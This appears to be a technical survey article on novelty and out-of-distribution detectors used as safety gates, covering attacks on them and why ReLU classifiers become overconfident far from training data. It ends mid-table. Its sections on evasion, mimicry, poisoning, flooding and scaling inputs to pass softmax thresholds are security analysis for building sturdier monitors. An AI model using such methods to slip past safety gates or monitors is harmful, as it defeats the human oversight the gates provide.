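# Overconfidence far from training data and adversarial attacks on novelty detectors

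## Novelty detectors, safety gates and the ways to attack them

A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input to a machine-learning system is, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often use the terms "novelty detector", "anomaly detector" and "out-of-distribution (OOD) detector" interchangeably (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). The "distribution" is the training distribution, the source of the inputs from which the system learned, and inputs typical of it are familiar.

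Novelty detectors matter for safety because a learned model produces an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, where its accuracy is unknown. A detector that recognised those inputs could stop the system before it acted. In the early 2000s, computer-security researchers studying programs that watch networks for intruders faced the question of whether a detector still works when someone chooses inputs to defeat it.

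A gate is a safeguard that lets a system act on unflagged inputs but stops it or calls a human on flagged ones. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a gate for robots that learn by imitating a person, tested on a physical cable-routing task. The method trains several copies of the robot's policy (the function from what the robot observes to what it does next), each on a different random resample of the human's demonstrations. The copies propose nearly the same action in familiar states but different actions in unfamiliar ones, where they have no demonstrations to imitate, so the variance of their proposals serves as the novelty score. A human takes the controls when either this variance or a separate estimate of the risk of failing the task passes its threshold.

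The supervisor sets a budget for their own time, say 1% of time steps, and the software sets the novelty threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of states the robot has already visited. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for several robots at once. Its score is the distance between a robot's run so far and the closest human demonstration, and its threshold is a percentile of the scores of successful runs. A robot that scores above the threshold joins a queue for the next idle operator. Neither procedure determines the score at which the robot becomes dangerous. That would take examples of the situations the gate is meant to catch, which designers rarely have.

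Designers also disagree about whether novelty alone should raise an alarm. In *ThriftyDAgger*, either novelty or risk is enough. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, require both novel observations and persistently uncertain actions, reasoning that a good policy can handle much that is new to it. Requiring both reduces false alarms but makes the detector easier to evade, since an attacker has to keep only one score low.

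### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A miss is a novel or hostile input that the detector accepts as familiar. A false alarm is a familiar, harmless input that it flags. Suppose a gate scores fifteen test inputs. Ten are familiar, with novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 15. Five are novel, with scores of 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

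| Flag scores above | Misses (of 5 novel) | False alarms (of 10 familiar) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 0 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the two groups overlap. The usual measure of this overlap is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. Here the novel input scores higher in 44 of the 50 pairs of a novel and a familiar input, so the AUROC is 0.88. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that novel inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones.

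Because a gate runs at one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want engineers to specify a detector by its detection rate at a given false-alarm rate. *RAPT* (2026), which describes a monitor for humanoid robots, takes a similar approach. It compares detectors in simulation at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% of episodes, and reports a detection rate of 89% over 78 trials on real hardware. How tolerable a given false-alarm rate is depends on how rare novel inputs are.

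The term "false positive" is easy to misread in this literature because its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) computes its results both ways. When familiar inputs are the positive class, a false positive is a novel input that the detector misses. When novel inputs are the positive class, it is a false alarm on a familiar input.

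*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor placed in front of a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of these lies in the extreme tails of the training images. The network erred on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The monitor flagged some of these errors, amounting to 4.1% of the test set, but it also flagged images that the network handled correctly, amounting to another 15.0%. About 21% of the flagged images therefore contained an error, against 20.2% of all images, so a flag gave almost no information about whether the network was wrong.

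The monitor is deliberately simple, and it was much more sensitive to the kind of change it measures. When the researchers added Gaussian noise at the mildest of three levels, it caught every error, but did so by flagging 99.8% of the images. A novelty detector measures whether an input is unfamiliar, which is different from whether the model is wrong about it.

### Five common scores

Most attacks in the machine-learning literature target one of a few novelty scores. For a classifier with K classes, softmax confidence takes the least computation. The network gives each class a raw score, or logit, f₁ to f_K. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The largest probability is the confidence, and the detector flags the input as novel if that confidence is low.

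The energy score is computed from the same logits as confidence: E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), with high energy counting as novelty. Adding 4 to every logit lowers the energy by 4 but leaves confidence unchanged, because confidence depends only on the differences between logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with one from a different data set. Their confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any sensible threshold to separate, while their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Both scores still depend only on the logits, and in a ReLU network, a common kind whose units output max(0, t), logits can grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data.

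Mahalanobis distance works one step earlier, on the features φ(x), the vector of activations in an inner layer. The designer fits a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ to the features of each class c, then computes the square root of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) for every class. The smallest result is the novelty score. Because of the inverse covariance, a deviation counts more in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary.

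The remaining two don't need class labels. A density model estimates p(x), how probable an input x is under the training distribution, and the score is −log p(x). An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, and its score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the original and the copy. This works only if the autoencoder rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Salehi and colleagues report problems with both methods even without an attack. Some density models assign abnormal inputs a higher likelihood than normal ones, and shifting a normal image by a single pixel can make its reconstruction error large.

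### Nature, adversaries and optimisers

Unfamiliar inputs reach a gate from three sources. Most arise naturally, from causes that don't depend on how the detector works. Hodge and colleagues list several, including a blurred camera, more rain or fog than the designers planned for, gaps in the training data where collection was too dangerous or expensive, and a move to a new setting, such as driving an American car on British roads.

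An adversary can choose inputs that the detector misses. Let s(x) be the novelty score and τ the threshold, as in the toy example. The miss rate is the probability that s(x) ≤ τ when x comes from a distribution P of novel inputs. A benchmark measures this rate for a fixed P, but an adversary picks P after studying s. With the threshold at 13, the toy detector misses two in five novel inputs. An adversary who learns that the inputs scoring 8 and 11 get through will send only those, without altering them, and the miss rate becomes 100%. The detector, the threshold and the benchmark AUROC of 0.88 stay the same.

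Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, model the contest between defender and attacker as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, and the attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the test inputs, which may use the training data and the finished classifier. The attacker deliberately breaks the usual assumption in learning theory that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, conclude that experiments cannot establish security, because they record only what happened, not everything that could happen. This argument correctly rules out proving a detector secure by experiment, but experiments can still prove that one is insecure, and most of what researchers know about attacks on neural detectors comes from such experiments.

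The third source is an optimiser, such as a planner that compares thousands of action sequences by predicted reward or a program that looks for the molecule with the highest predicted potency. Nobody intends harm, but a search for high predictions tends to end where the predictions are too high. Suppose that one random candidate in 1,000 has a wildly inflated prediction and also passes the novelty gate. Among 10,000 independent candidates, the probability of at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 0.99995. If its prediction is higher than all the accurate ones, the search returns it. A detector's miss rate on random candidates is therefore the wrong measure of risk for an optimiser, as it is for an adversary.

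### Attacks during training and at use

The standard classification of attacks on learning systems comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), whose running example is an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for signs of attack. The paper sorts attacks by three properties. The first is influence, which separates causative attacks, which alter what the system learns, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished system without changing its training. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets hostile inputs accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The 2006 definition of an availability attack counts both false alarms and missed attacks, but the same group's 2010 version narrows it to harm that usually comes through false alarms. The third is specificity, which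 ranges from attacks that need one particular input to succeed to attacks for which any input will do. The less specific an attack is, the easier it is to carry out.

For a novelty gate, influence and harm give four cells:

| | Aim: misses (integrity) | Aim: false alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| At use (exploratory) | Evasion, including mimicry | Flooding |
| During training (causative) | Gradual poisoning | Poisoning that makes familiar inputs look novel |

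Evasion means changing an input to a deployed detector so that the detector misses it. Mimicry is evasion in which the attacker reaches a hostile goal through behaviour that the detector has learned to classify as normal, for example by rewriting an exploit so that its system calls look like an ordinary program's.

Gradual poisoning works only against detectors that keep learning. The attacker sends a series of inputs, each just familiar enough for the detector to accept, which slowly shift what it classifies as normal. The attacker cannot change the stored training data but can add to it by sending traffic, which Kloft and Laskov describe as having permission to append but not to write. An attacker can also use poisoning to cause false alarms. In a hypothetical case from Barreno and colleagues, an attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and a filter that trains on it starts to block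 legitimate mail.

Flooding is the deliberate production of false alarms to exhaust, distract or discredit the people who handle them. Kloft and Laskov mention its crudest form, in which the attacker sends so much junk data that the operator turns the detector off. A detector that is off misses every attack, so the two columns of the table are less separate than they look. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues knew of few availability attacks on learning components that did not interfere with training, and they suspected that attackers without control of the training had easier ways to deny service. That reasoning is weaker for a gate with a human behind it, because the operator's attention is limited and every flag uses some of it.

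A small change to a familiar image can make a classifier name the wrong object while the image still looks normal to a person. Dario and colleagues count such adversarial examples as errors inside the training distribution, and on that view a novelty detector doesn't need to catch them. Others propose novelty detectors as a defence against them. A claim that a detector "resists attack" can therefore mean either that it detects tampering with familiar inputs or that it still flags strange inputs after tampering, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

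### What attackers know and how much they may change

A white-box attacker knows the detector's architecture, parameters and threshold. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient of the novelty score with respect to the input and use it to change the input until the score drops below the threshold. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the response. Each attempt against a safety gate reveals at least one bit, because the robot either stops or carries on. Barreno and colleagues observe that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the detector draws may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, whereas one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes.

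Hiding a detector's design makes it harder to attack, and Barreno and colleagues list secrecy among the defences, but security engineers don't rely on it. Kloft and Laskov adopt Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a safeguard must hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. They add a reason specific to anomaly detection, which is that anyone who can listen to the same traffic can train nearly the same detector. The fair test of a defence is therefore an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

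Attackers are limited by what they know and by how much they may change an input. A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an input x. It is usually a limit ε on the change to any single pixel, so that the altered input x′ satisfies |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. If brightness ranges from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, each pixel may change by up to 8 levels, which people seldom notice. Outside image recognition, the limits depend on what the attacker wants to achieve. An exploit must still run, and spam garbled to pass a filter sells less. Kloft and Laskov also consider attackers who control only a fixed share of the traffic, or who must keep the false-alarm rate low to stay unnoticed.

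A small perturbation budget ε makes sense when a person might compare the altered input with the original. But people see many of an automated gate's inputs only if the gate raises an alarm, and for those inputs the budget is mostly a convention that lets researchers compare results. An optimiser doesn't start from an original input and may propose anything in its search space.

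## Why ReLU classifiers grow confident far from the training data

A detector that thresholds softmax confidence works only if the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. A ReLU network is instead more confident on inputs that are far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the network put nearly all its probability on one class. Finding such inputs requires no search, and higher accuracy doesn't remove them, because the proof depends only on the kind of function a ReLU network computes.

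### Regions and rays

A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x + b), where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. It outputs zero on one side of the flat boundary w·x + b = 0 and an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on the other. Each pattern of on and off units that occurs defines a region of the input space. Within a region the whole network is affine, because it is a composition of affine functions. N hidden units have at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

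A network with a single input x and the output max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) has three linear regions, with slope 0 below x = 0, slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope −1 above 1. In a classifier with K classes, the logits on each region have the form f(x) = Vx + a. The matrix V has one row v_k for each class k, a is a vector of constants, and both differ from region to region. Hein and colleagues note that convolutions, residual connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU units preserve this piecewise linear structure.

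Each region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. As the scale α grows, the ray αx from an input x passes from region to region. It can't return to a region it has left, because by convexity the stretch in between would also lie in that region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the network is a single affine function along the ray, with a fixed matrix V and vector a.

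In the last linear region that the ray αx enters, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. The gap between two logits therefore grows linearly with α, and the softmax probability of the class with the largest logit approaches 1.

### The theorem

Suppose a ReLU network computes f(x) = Vₗx + aₗ on each region Qₗ, and no Vₗ has two identical rows. Then for almost any x in ℝᵈ and any ε > 0, there are a scale α > 0 and a class k such that the softmax probability of k at αx is at least 1 − ε. This probability tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

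To finish the proof, let k be the class with the largest value of v_k·x in the final region. Its softmax probability is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(α(vⱼ − v_k)·x + aⱼ − a_k)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every (vⱼ − v_k)·x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, whatever the constants are.

"Almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_k·x. If no two rows are identical, these ties occur only on a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of producing one. The rows must differ because the gap between two classes with the same row would stay constant however far the input moved.

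Suppose the matrix for the final region has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the constants are zero, and x = (1, 0.5). The logits at scale 1 are 1, 0.5 and −1.5. The table lists values at increasing scales along the ray, with the energy score from the previous section in the last column.

| Scale α | Logits | Confidence | Confidence with logits divided by 10 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | −1.52 |
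| 10 | 10, 5, −15 | 0.993 | 0.59 | −10.01 |
| 20 | 20, 10, −30 | 0.99995 | 0.73 | −20.00 |
| 100 | 100, 50, −150 | 1 − 2×10⁻²² | 0.993 | −100.00 |

Along the direction x = (1, 1), the first two logits stay equal and confidence approaches 0.5 instead of 1. In any slightly different direction, the two logits are no longer equal and confidence again approaches 1.

The energy score does no better. It falls without limit as the input moves away from the training data, which makes the input look increasingly familiar. It would rise only along a ray on which every logit falls, and ordinary training does not ensure that.

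### Why temperature and thresholds don't help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. Engineers use it to correct miscalibration, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy on data similar to the training set. If a classifier is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 95% confidence, a suitable T lowers that confidence to about 80%. The theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, where calibration data can't be used to measure accuracy. A network can be perfectly calibrated on the training distribution and still assign nearly 100% confidence to every input beyond some distance from it.

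In the example, a temperature of T = 10 gives the network the same confidence at scale 100 that it had at scale 10 without temperature scaling. The network still becomes overconfident, but ten times further out. With only two classes, temperature also doesn't change how inputs rank by novelty, because confidence remains an increasing function of the same logit gap.

Raising the threshold has a similar effect. The gap between the two largest logits in the example is 0.5α, so confidence passes 1 − ε at a scale of about 2T·ln((1 − ε)/ε). At T = 1 this is 13.8 for a threshold of 99.9% and 27.6 for one of 99.9999%, so making ε a thousand times smaller only doubles the scale. In single-precision arithmetic, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 from a scale of about 34. Beyond that, no threshold can flag the input without also flagging every familiar one.

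In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) apply temperature scaling to a toy problem with two classes. With the temperature chosen in the standard way, the network is still confident almost everywhere in a plot that extends well beyond the data. Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the softmax output can solve the problem and that the network itself has to change. For ordinary ReLU networks, this follows from the theorem if the processing uses only the confidence.

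### A classifier whose confidence falls with distance

High confidence far from the data isn't a property of classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compare an input with each of N training points x₁ to x_N. The logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σₗ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the α_kl are learned weights and γ sets how quickly the influence of a training point fades. Far from every training point all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are close to zero as well, and softmax spreads the probability evenly.

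The theorem also gives a distance from the training data that is enough to make the class probabilities nearly equal. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. If r² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)), then each of the K classes has a probability within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 once r reaches 2.64. Making A a thousand times larger raises that distance only to about 3.7.

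The two theorems differ because an RBF unit's response fades as an input moves away from the unit's center in any direction, while a ReLU unit's response keeps growing as an input moves farther to one side of a boundary, even if the training data never came near that region. In 2018 Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to obtain a guarantee like the RBF one for a class of neural networks.

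### How far is far?

The theorem doesn't specify how far from the training data a network becomes certain, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They trained networks normally on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object). They then generated images of uniform random noise, with every value between 0 and 1, and found the smallest factor α ≥ 1 by which they had to multiply each image for the network to reach 99.9% confidence. Each median below comes from 10,000 trials.

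| Training data | Test error | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Noise values above 1 at that factor | Over 95% confident after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The factors are small. The most accurate of the four networks needed a factor of only 1.5, which is hardly "far away", so a low test error does not indicate that a network becomes certain only at a great distance. The experiment also included networks whose training penalised confidence on noise. Scaling still raised their confidence to 99.9%, although most of them needed larger factors.

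Many values in the scaled noise images exceed the maximum of 1, so the images aren't valid. For the last column, Hein and colleagues projected them back into the valid range by cutting every value above 1 down to 1. The networks remained more than 95% confident on nearly all of them. The fourth column, which follows from the factor alone, helps to interpret this result. At a factor of 28.1, noise values stay below 1 only if they started below 0.036, so a projected SVHN image is almost entirely white with scattered darker values. The experiment shows that valid images of this kind can produce high confidence, but not that valid noise images in general do.

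*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) went much further out, scaling noise images by a fixed factor of 10,000. With the confidence threshold set so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, the standard networks missed between 99.4% and 100% of the scaled noise images across five data sets. They also missed at least 99.7% of the inputs made by starting from a noise image and moving 10,000 units in a random direction. The theorem covers rays from the origin, but the convexity argument works for a ray from any starting point.

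Because ReLU classifiers grow confident far from the training data, an attacker who can write arbitrary numbers into the input can get past a gate that uses a softmax threshold without gradients, queries or any knowledge of the network. Rejecting values outside the sensor's range stops this particular attack, and such a check is easy to add where inputs have a natural range, as images do.

These inputs are very different from the adversarial examples of the previous section, because scaling changes the input enormously and the change doesn't have to be chosen carefully. The theorem concerns points far beyond changes of ε per pixel, so it still holds for a network that resists every change up to that size.

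### One extreme value is enough

Often only one part of an input goes out of range, such as a single blood value in a patient's record. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) adapts the theorem to this case by scaling a single feature and holding the rest fixed. The fixed features then act like part of the constant a, and the argument about the final region still holds. In the worked example, scaling only the first coordinate by 10 gives logits of 10, 0.5 and −10.5 and a confidence of 0.99993, higher than the 0.993 from scaling both coordinates.

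The condition has to change slightly, however. Ulmer and Cinà require that the final region's matrix have no zero entries and that its column for the scaled feature have no duplicate entries. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, prove a version for any subset of features but keep the original condition that whole rows must differ. That isn't quite enough, because the rows must differ in the columns being scaled. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ, but scaling the first feature adds the same amount to both logits and leaves the confidence unchanged. Trained weights will rarely violate the stricter condition, so the gap makes little practical difference.

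In Hoffmann and Klein's application, time is an input with no natural upper limit. Their model predicts whether a person has normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, its date and the person's earlier records. The training data come from 242 people scanned between 2005 and 2008, and the later test data run from 2016 to 2025. They report that the limiting behaviour already appears at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond a person's recorded history. A range check doesn't help because the model is meant to predict for future dates, which all lie outside the training range.

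Ulmer and Cinà prove that for ReLU classifiers, the usual measures of disagreement among several trained networks also settle to fixed values as a feature grows. This may limit the use of disagreement to detect unfamiliar data, even though networks that agree on familiar data might disagree elsewhere. The result covers the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mutual information between the prediction and the network's parameters. It applies to ensembles and to dropout, which produces varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off units.

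An uncertainty score that settles at a fixed value far from the training data isn't necessarily low. Suppose the five networks in an ensemble each become certain, three of class A and two of class B. The averaged probabilities settle at 0.6 and 0.4, and a detector could flag the input. If all five choose A, the ensemble is as certain as a single network. The score doesn't keep rising with distance in either case, and which case occurs depends on how the networks extrapolate where no data constrained them. In two-dimensional experiments, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended regions of constant certainty for an ordinary ensemble and for dropout. An ensemble trained to keep its members diverse showed less of this.

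### Where the proof stops

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image that already contains a value of 1 can't be scaled up and remain valid. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network is confident on strange but valid images.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested image classifiers on simple synthetic pictures that any good detector should flag, including plain black, white and grey ones. Again the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. With a vision transformer, softmax confidence missed at most 0.5% of the pictures on each of seven tests. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it missed none of the black, white and grey pictures but missed 60.5% of the pictures on another test. With the same architecture pretrained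 on a larger image collection, it missed 13.5% on that test. So within a bounded range, confidence can work very well or fail badly on similarly simple inputs, and the theorem doesn't predict which.

A second exception arises if every unit in some layer switches off along a ray. Nothing from the input then reaches the output, so V is zero and all its rows are identical. The later layers hold the logits constant, so confidence stays fixed with distance, whether high or low. Hein and colleagues regard the condition on the rows as very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant anyway. A rough calculation supports them. If the weights of 20 units pointed in independent random directions, a given direction would eventually switch off all 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Where the condition fails in a region, the theorem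 does not apply to rays that end there, but it can still apply to others. A network whose V had identical rows in every outer region would escape the theorem altogether, but Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce this in training, let alone verify it for all those regions.

The proof doesn't cover smooth activation functions, because networks that use them aren't piecewise affine. The most common is GELU, which multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. In a plain feedforward network, however, if softmax confidence approaches 1 along a ray with ReLU, it also does with GELU. The two functions never differ by more than about 0.17, so replacing one with the other throughout the network, with the weights unchanged, shifts the logits by at most some constant, however distant the input.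 That shift can't cancel a gap between logits that grows in proportion to α.

### Normalisation and transformers

Some normalisation layers limit how confident a network can become. Layer normalisation takes the activations that one input produces in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the activations grow tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and the result stays the same. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits of a network with layer normalisation are therefore bounded, so its confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation doesn't impose this limit. Once the network is trained, it rescales activations by fixed statistics from the training data, which is an affine map, so the theorem still applies.

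Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, examined the same contrast for networks that predict a number. Their theory covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Adding one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. They extend the bound to almost all popular activation functions, including GELU.

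The guarantee depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, even with layer normalisation, there may be no single bound on the output that holds for all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well.

Ziomek and colleagues tested ordinary finite networks on a protein data set, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance in the target, against 31% for the network without it. On proteins in the training size range, they explained about 60% and 58% respectively. Ziomek and colleagues warn that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, because in some problems the correct answer continues the trend in the training data.

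A bound on the logits can also be far too loose to help a novelty detector. Layer normalisation over 512 units, without learned scaling, produces a vector of length √512, or about 22.6. If the output layer follows directly and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 22.6 before bias terms are added. With two classes, that allows a confidence of 1 − 1.5×10⁻¹⁰. Along a ray, the confidence then levels off instead of climbing to 1, but it may level off above any threshold a designer would choose.

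Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, usually contain layer normalisation throughout and multiply activations by one another in their attention layers. They therefore aren't piecewise affine, and the theorem doesn't cover them. A language model's input is also a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and a token can't be multiplied by 10,000. Ulmer and Cinà note that arguments about limits aren't available for such discrete inputs. Transformers may still be confident about strange text, but evidence about whether they are has to come from elsewhere.

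### Natural shifts often lower confidence

Some of that evidence suggests that networks become more cautious as inputs move away from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text, using eight data sets with shifts such as image corruption, drawings in place of photographs, and product reviews from a different source. They measured the size of each shift by training a small model to tell the training data from the shifted data. The more easily the two could be told apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is 10% for each.

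Kang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network's internal features. Training tunes each layer's weights to the few directions that contain the features of familiar inputs. The features of a rotated digit or a noisy photograph fall partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. By the last layers the constant offsets dominate, and in the trained networks these offsets alone produced an output close to the cautious answer.

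This is compatible with the theorem, because the two results concern different ways of leaving the training distribution. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, whereas the theorem lets the length grow without limit. In a ReLU network without offsets, scaling up the input by a factor of α multiplies every logit by α. If a shifted input produces small logits, they therefore grow slowly as the input is scaled up, and the network becomes nearly certain only at a larger scale. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.01 at scale 1, confidence is barely above 50%, but it reaches 99.9% at a scale of about 690.

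A softmax gate can thus help with blur, unusual weather or an unfamiliar style of picture, where the values stay in their normal range, but be useless against a single extremely large value. The reassuring results for natural shifts also don't carry over to inputs that someone has chosen. Kang and colleagues report that predictions don't always become more cautious, and they name adversarial inputs as the exception.

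## Ways to keep confidence low far from the data

A ReLU network's overconfidence comes from the kind of function it computes, so researchers have tried changing that function, its training data, or how its output is converted to a probability. Some methods have been shown to lower confidence only through experiments, while others are proven to limit it on inputs far from the training data.

### Training on noise

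The most direct remedy is to train the network to be unsure about noise. Hein and colleagues call the simple form CEDA (confidence-enhancing data augmentation). It minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · E_z[max_k log p_k(z)],

where L is the usual classification loss on the N training images, z is a random noise image and p_k(z) is the softmax probability of class k. The second term is smallest when every class has the same probability. With λ = 1, half of each batch is noise. Some noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled and others are uniform random values, all blurred and rescaled to the full range of brightness.

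Random samples cover little of the space of noise images, so the network may stay confident between them. ACET (adversarial confidence-enhancing training) therefore searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, and penalises that confidence. The search takes 40 gradient steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with 200 steps. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

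| Unfamiliar input | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 test images altered by up to 0.1 per pixel | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

CEDA separates plain noise from photographs perfectly, but under attack it does no better than normal training, and the altered noise nearly always looks more familiar than a real CIFAR-10 photograph. On MNIST, however, CEDA withstood the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.998. ACET withstood the attack on all four data sets without a notable loss of accuracy, but it requires a gradient search for every noise image. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images far more than noise does.

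The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET, because it is still a ReLU network. ACET raised the median factor by which Hein and colleagues had to scale noise to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN. The factor stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST. After projection back into the valid range, 3.4% of the scaled images still got more than 95% confidence on CIFAR-10, and 50.2% did on SVHN. Training on noise moves the overconfident region outwards by an unpredictable amount.

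### An extra class that wins far away

A designer can also add a "none of these" class and train it on unrelated images. If the new class's logit is linear in the features, like those of the other classes, the theorem applies to it too, and the new class is not guaranteed to have the highest logit far from the training data.

In PreLoad, Rashid and colleagues give the extra class a faster-growing logit, w·φ(x)² + b. Here φ(x) is the vector of last-layer features, each squared separately, and every weight in w is positive. When the features grow in proportion to the scale α, the ordinary logits grow at most linearly in α, while the extra one grows quadratically. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class's probability can then tend to 1. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction, under a condition on the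 rows similar to that of the original theorem.

The proof doesn't give the distance at which this happens. If the three-class example from the previous section uses the input itself as the features, and the extra class has weights of 0.1 and an offset of −5, then the extra class's logit at scale α along the ray is 0.125α² − 5. At scale 10 the network still gives an ordinary class 92% probability, compared with 99.3% without the extra class. The extra logit overtakes the others at a scale of about 11.5, and by scale 20 the extra class has practically all the probability.

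Rashid and colleagues compared PreLoad with several alternatives. One, outlier exposure, trains a network to give uniform predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. Another fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of familiar inputs. The table gives miss rates with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. "Far noise" is noise multiplied by 10,000, and "novel images" are six sets within the valid range, including other image collections and noise.

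| Method | Far noise, CIFAR-10 | Novel images, CIFAR-10 | Novel images, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
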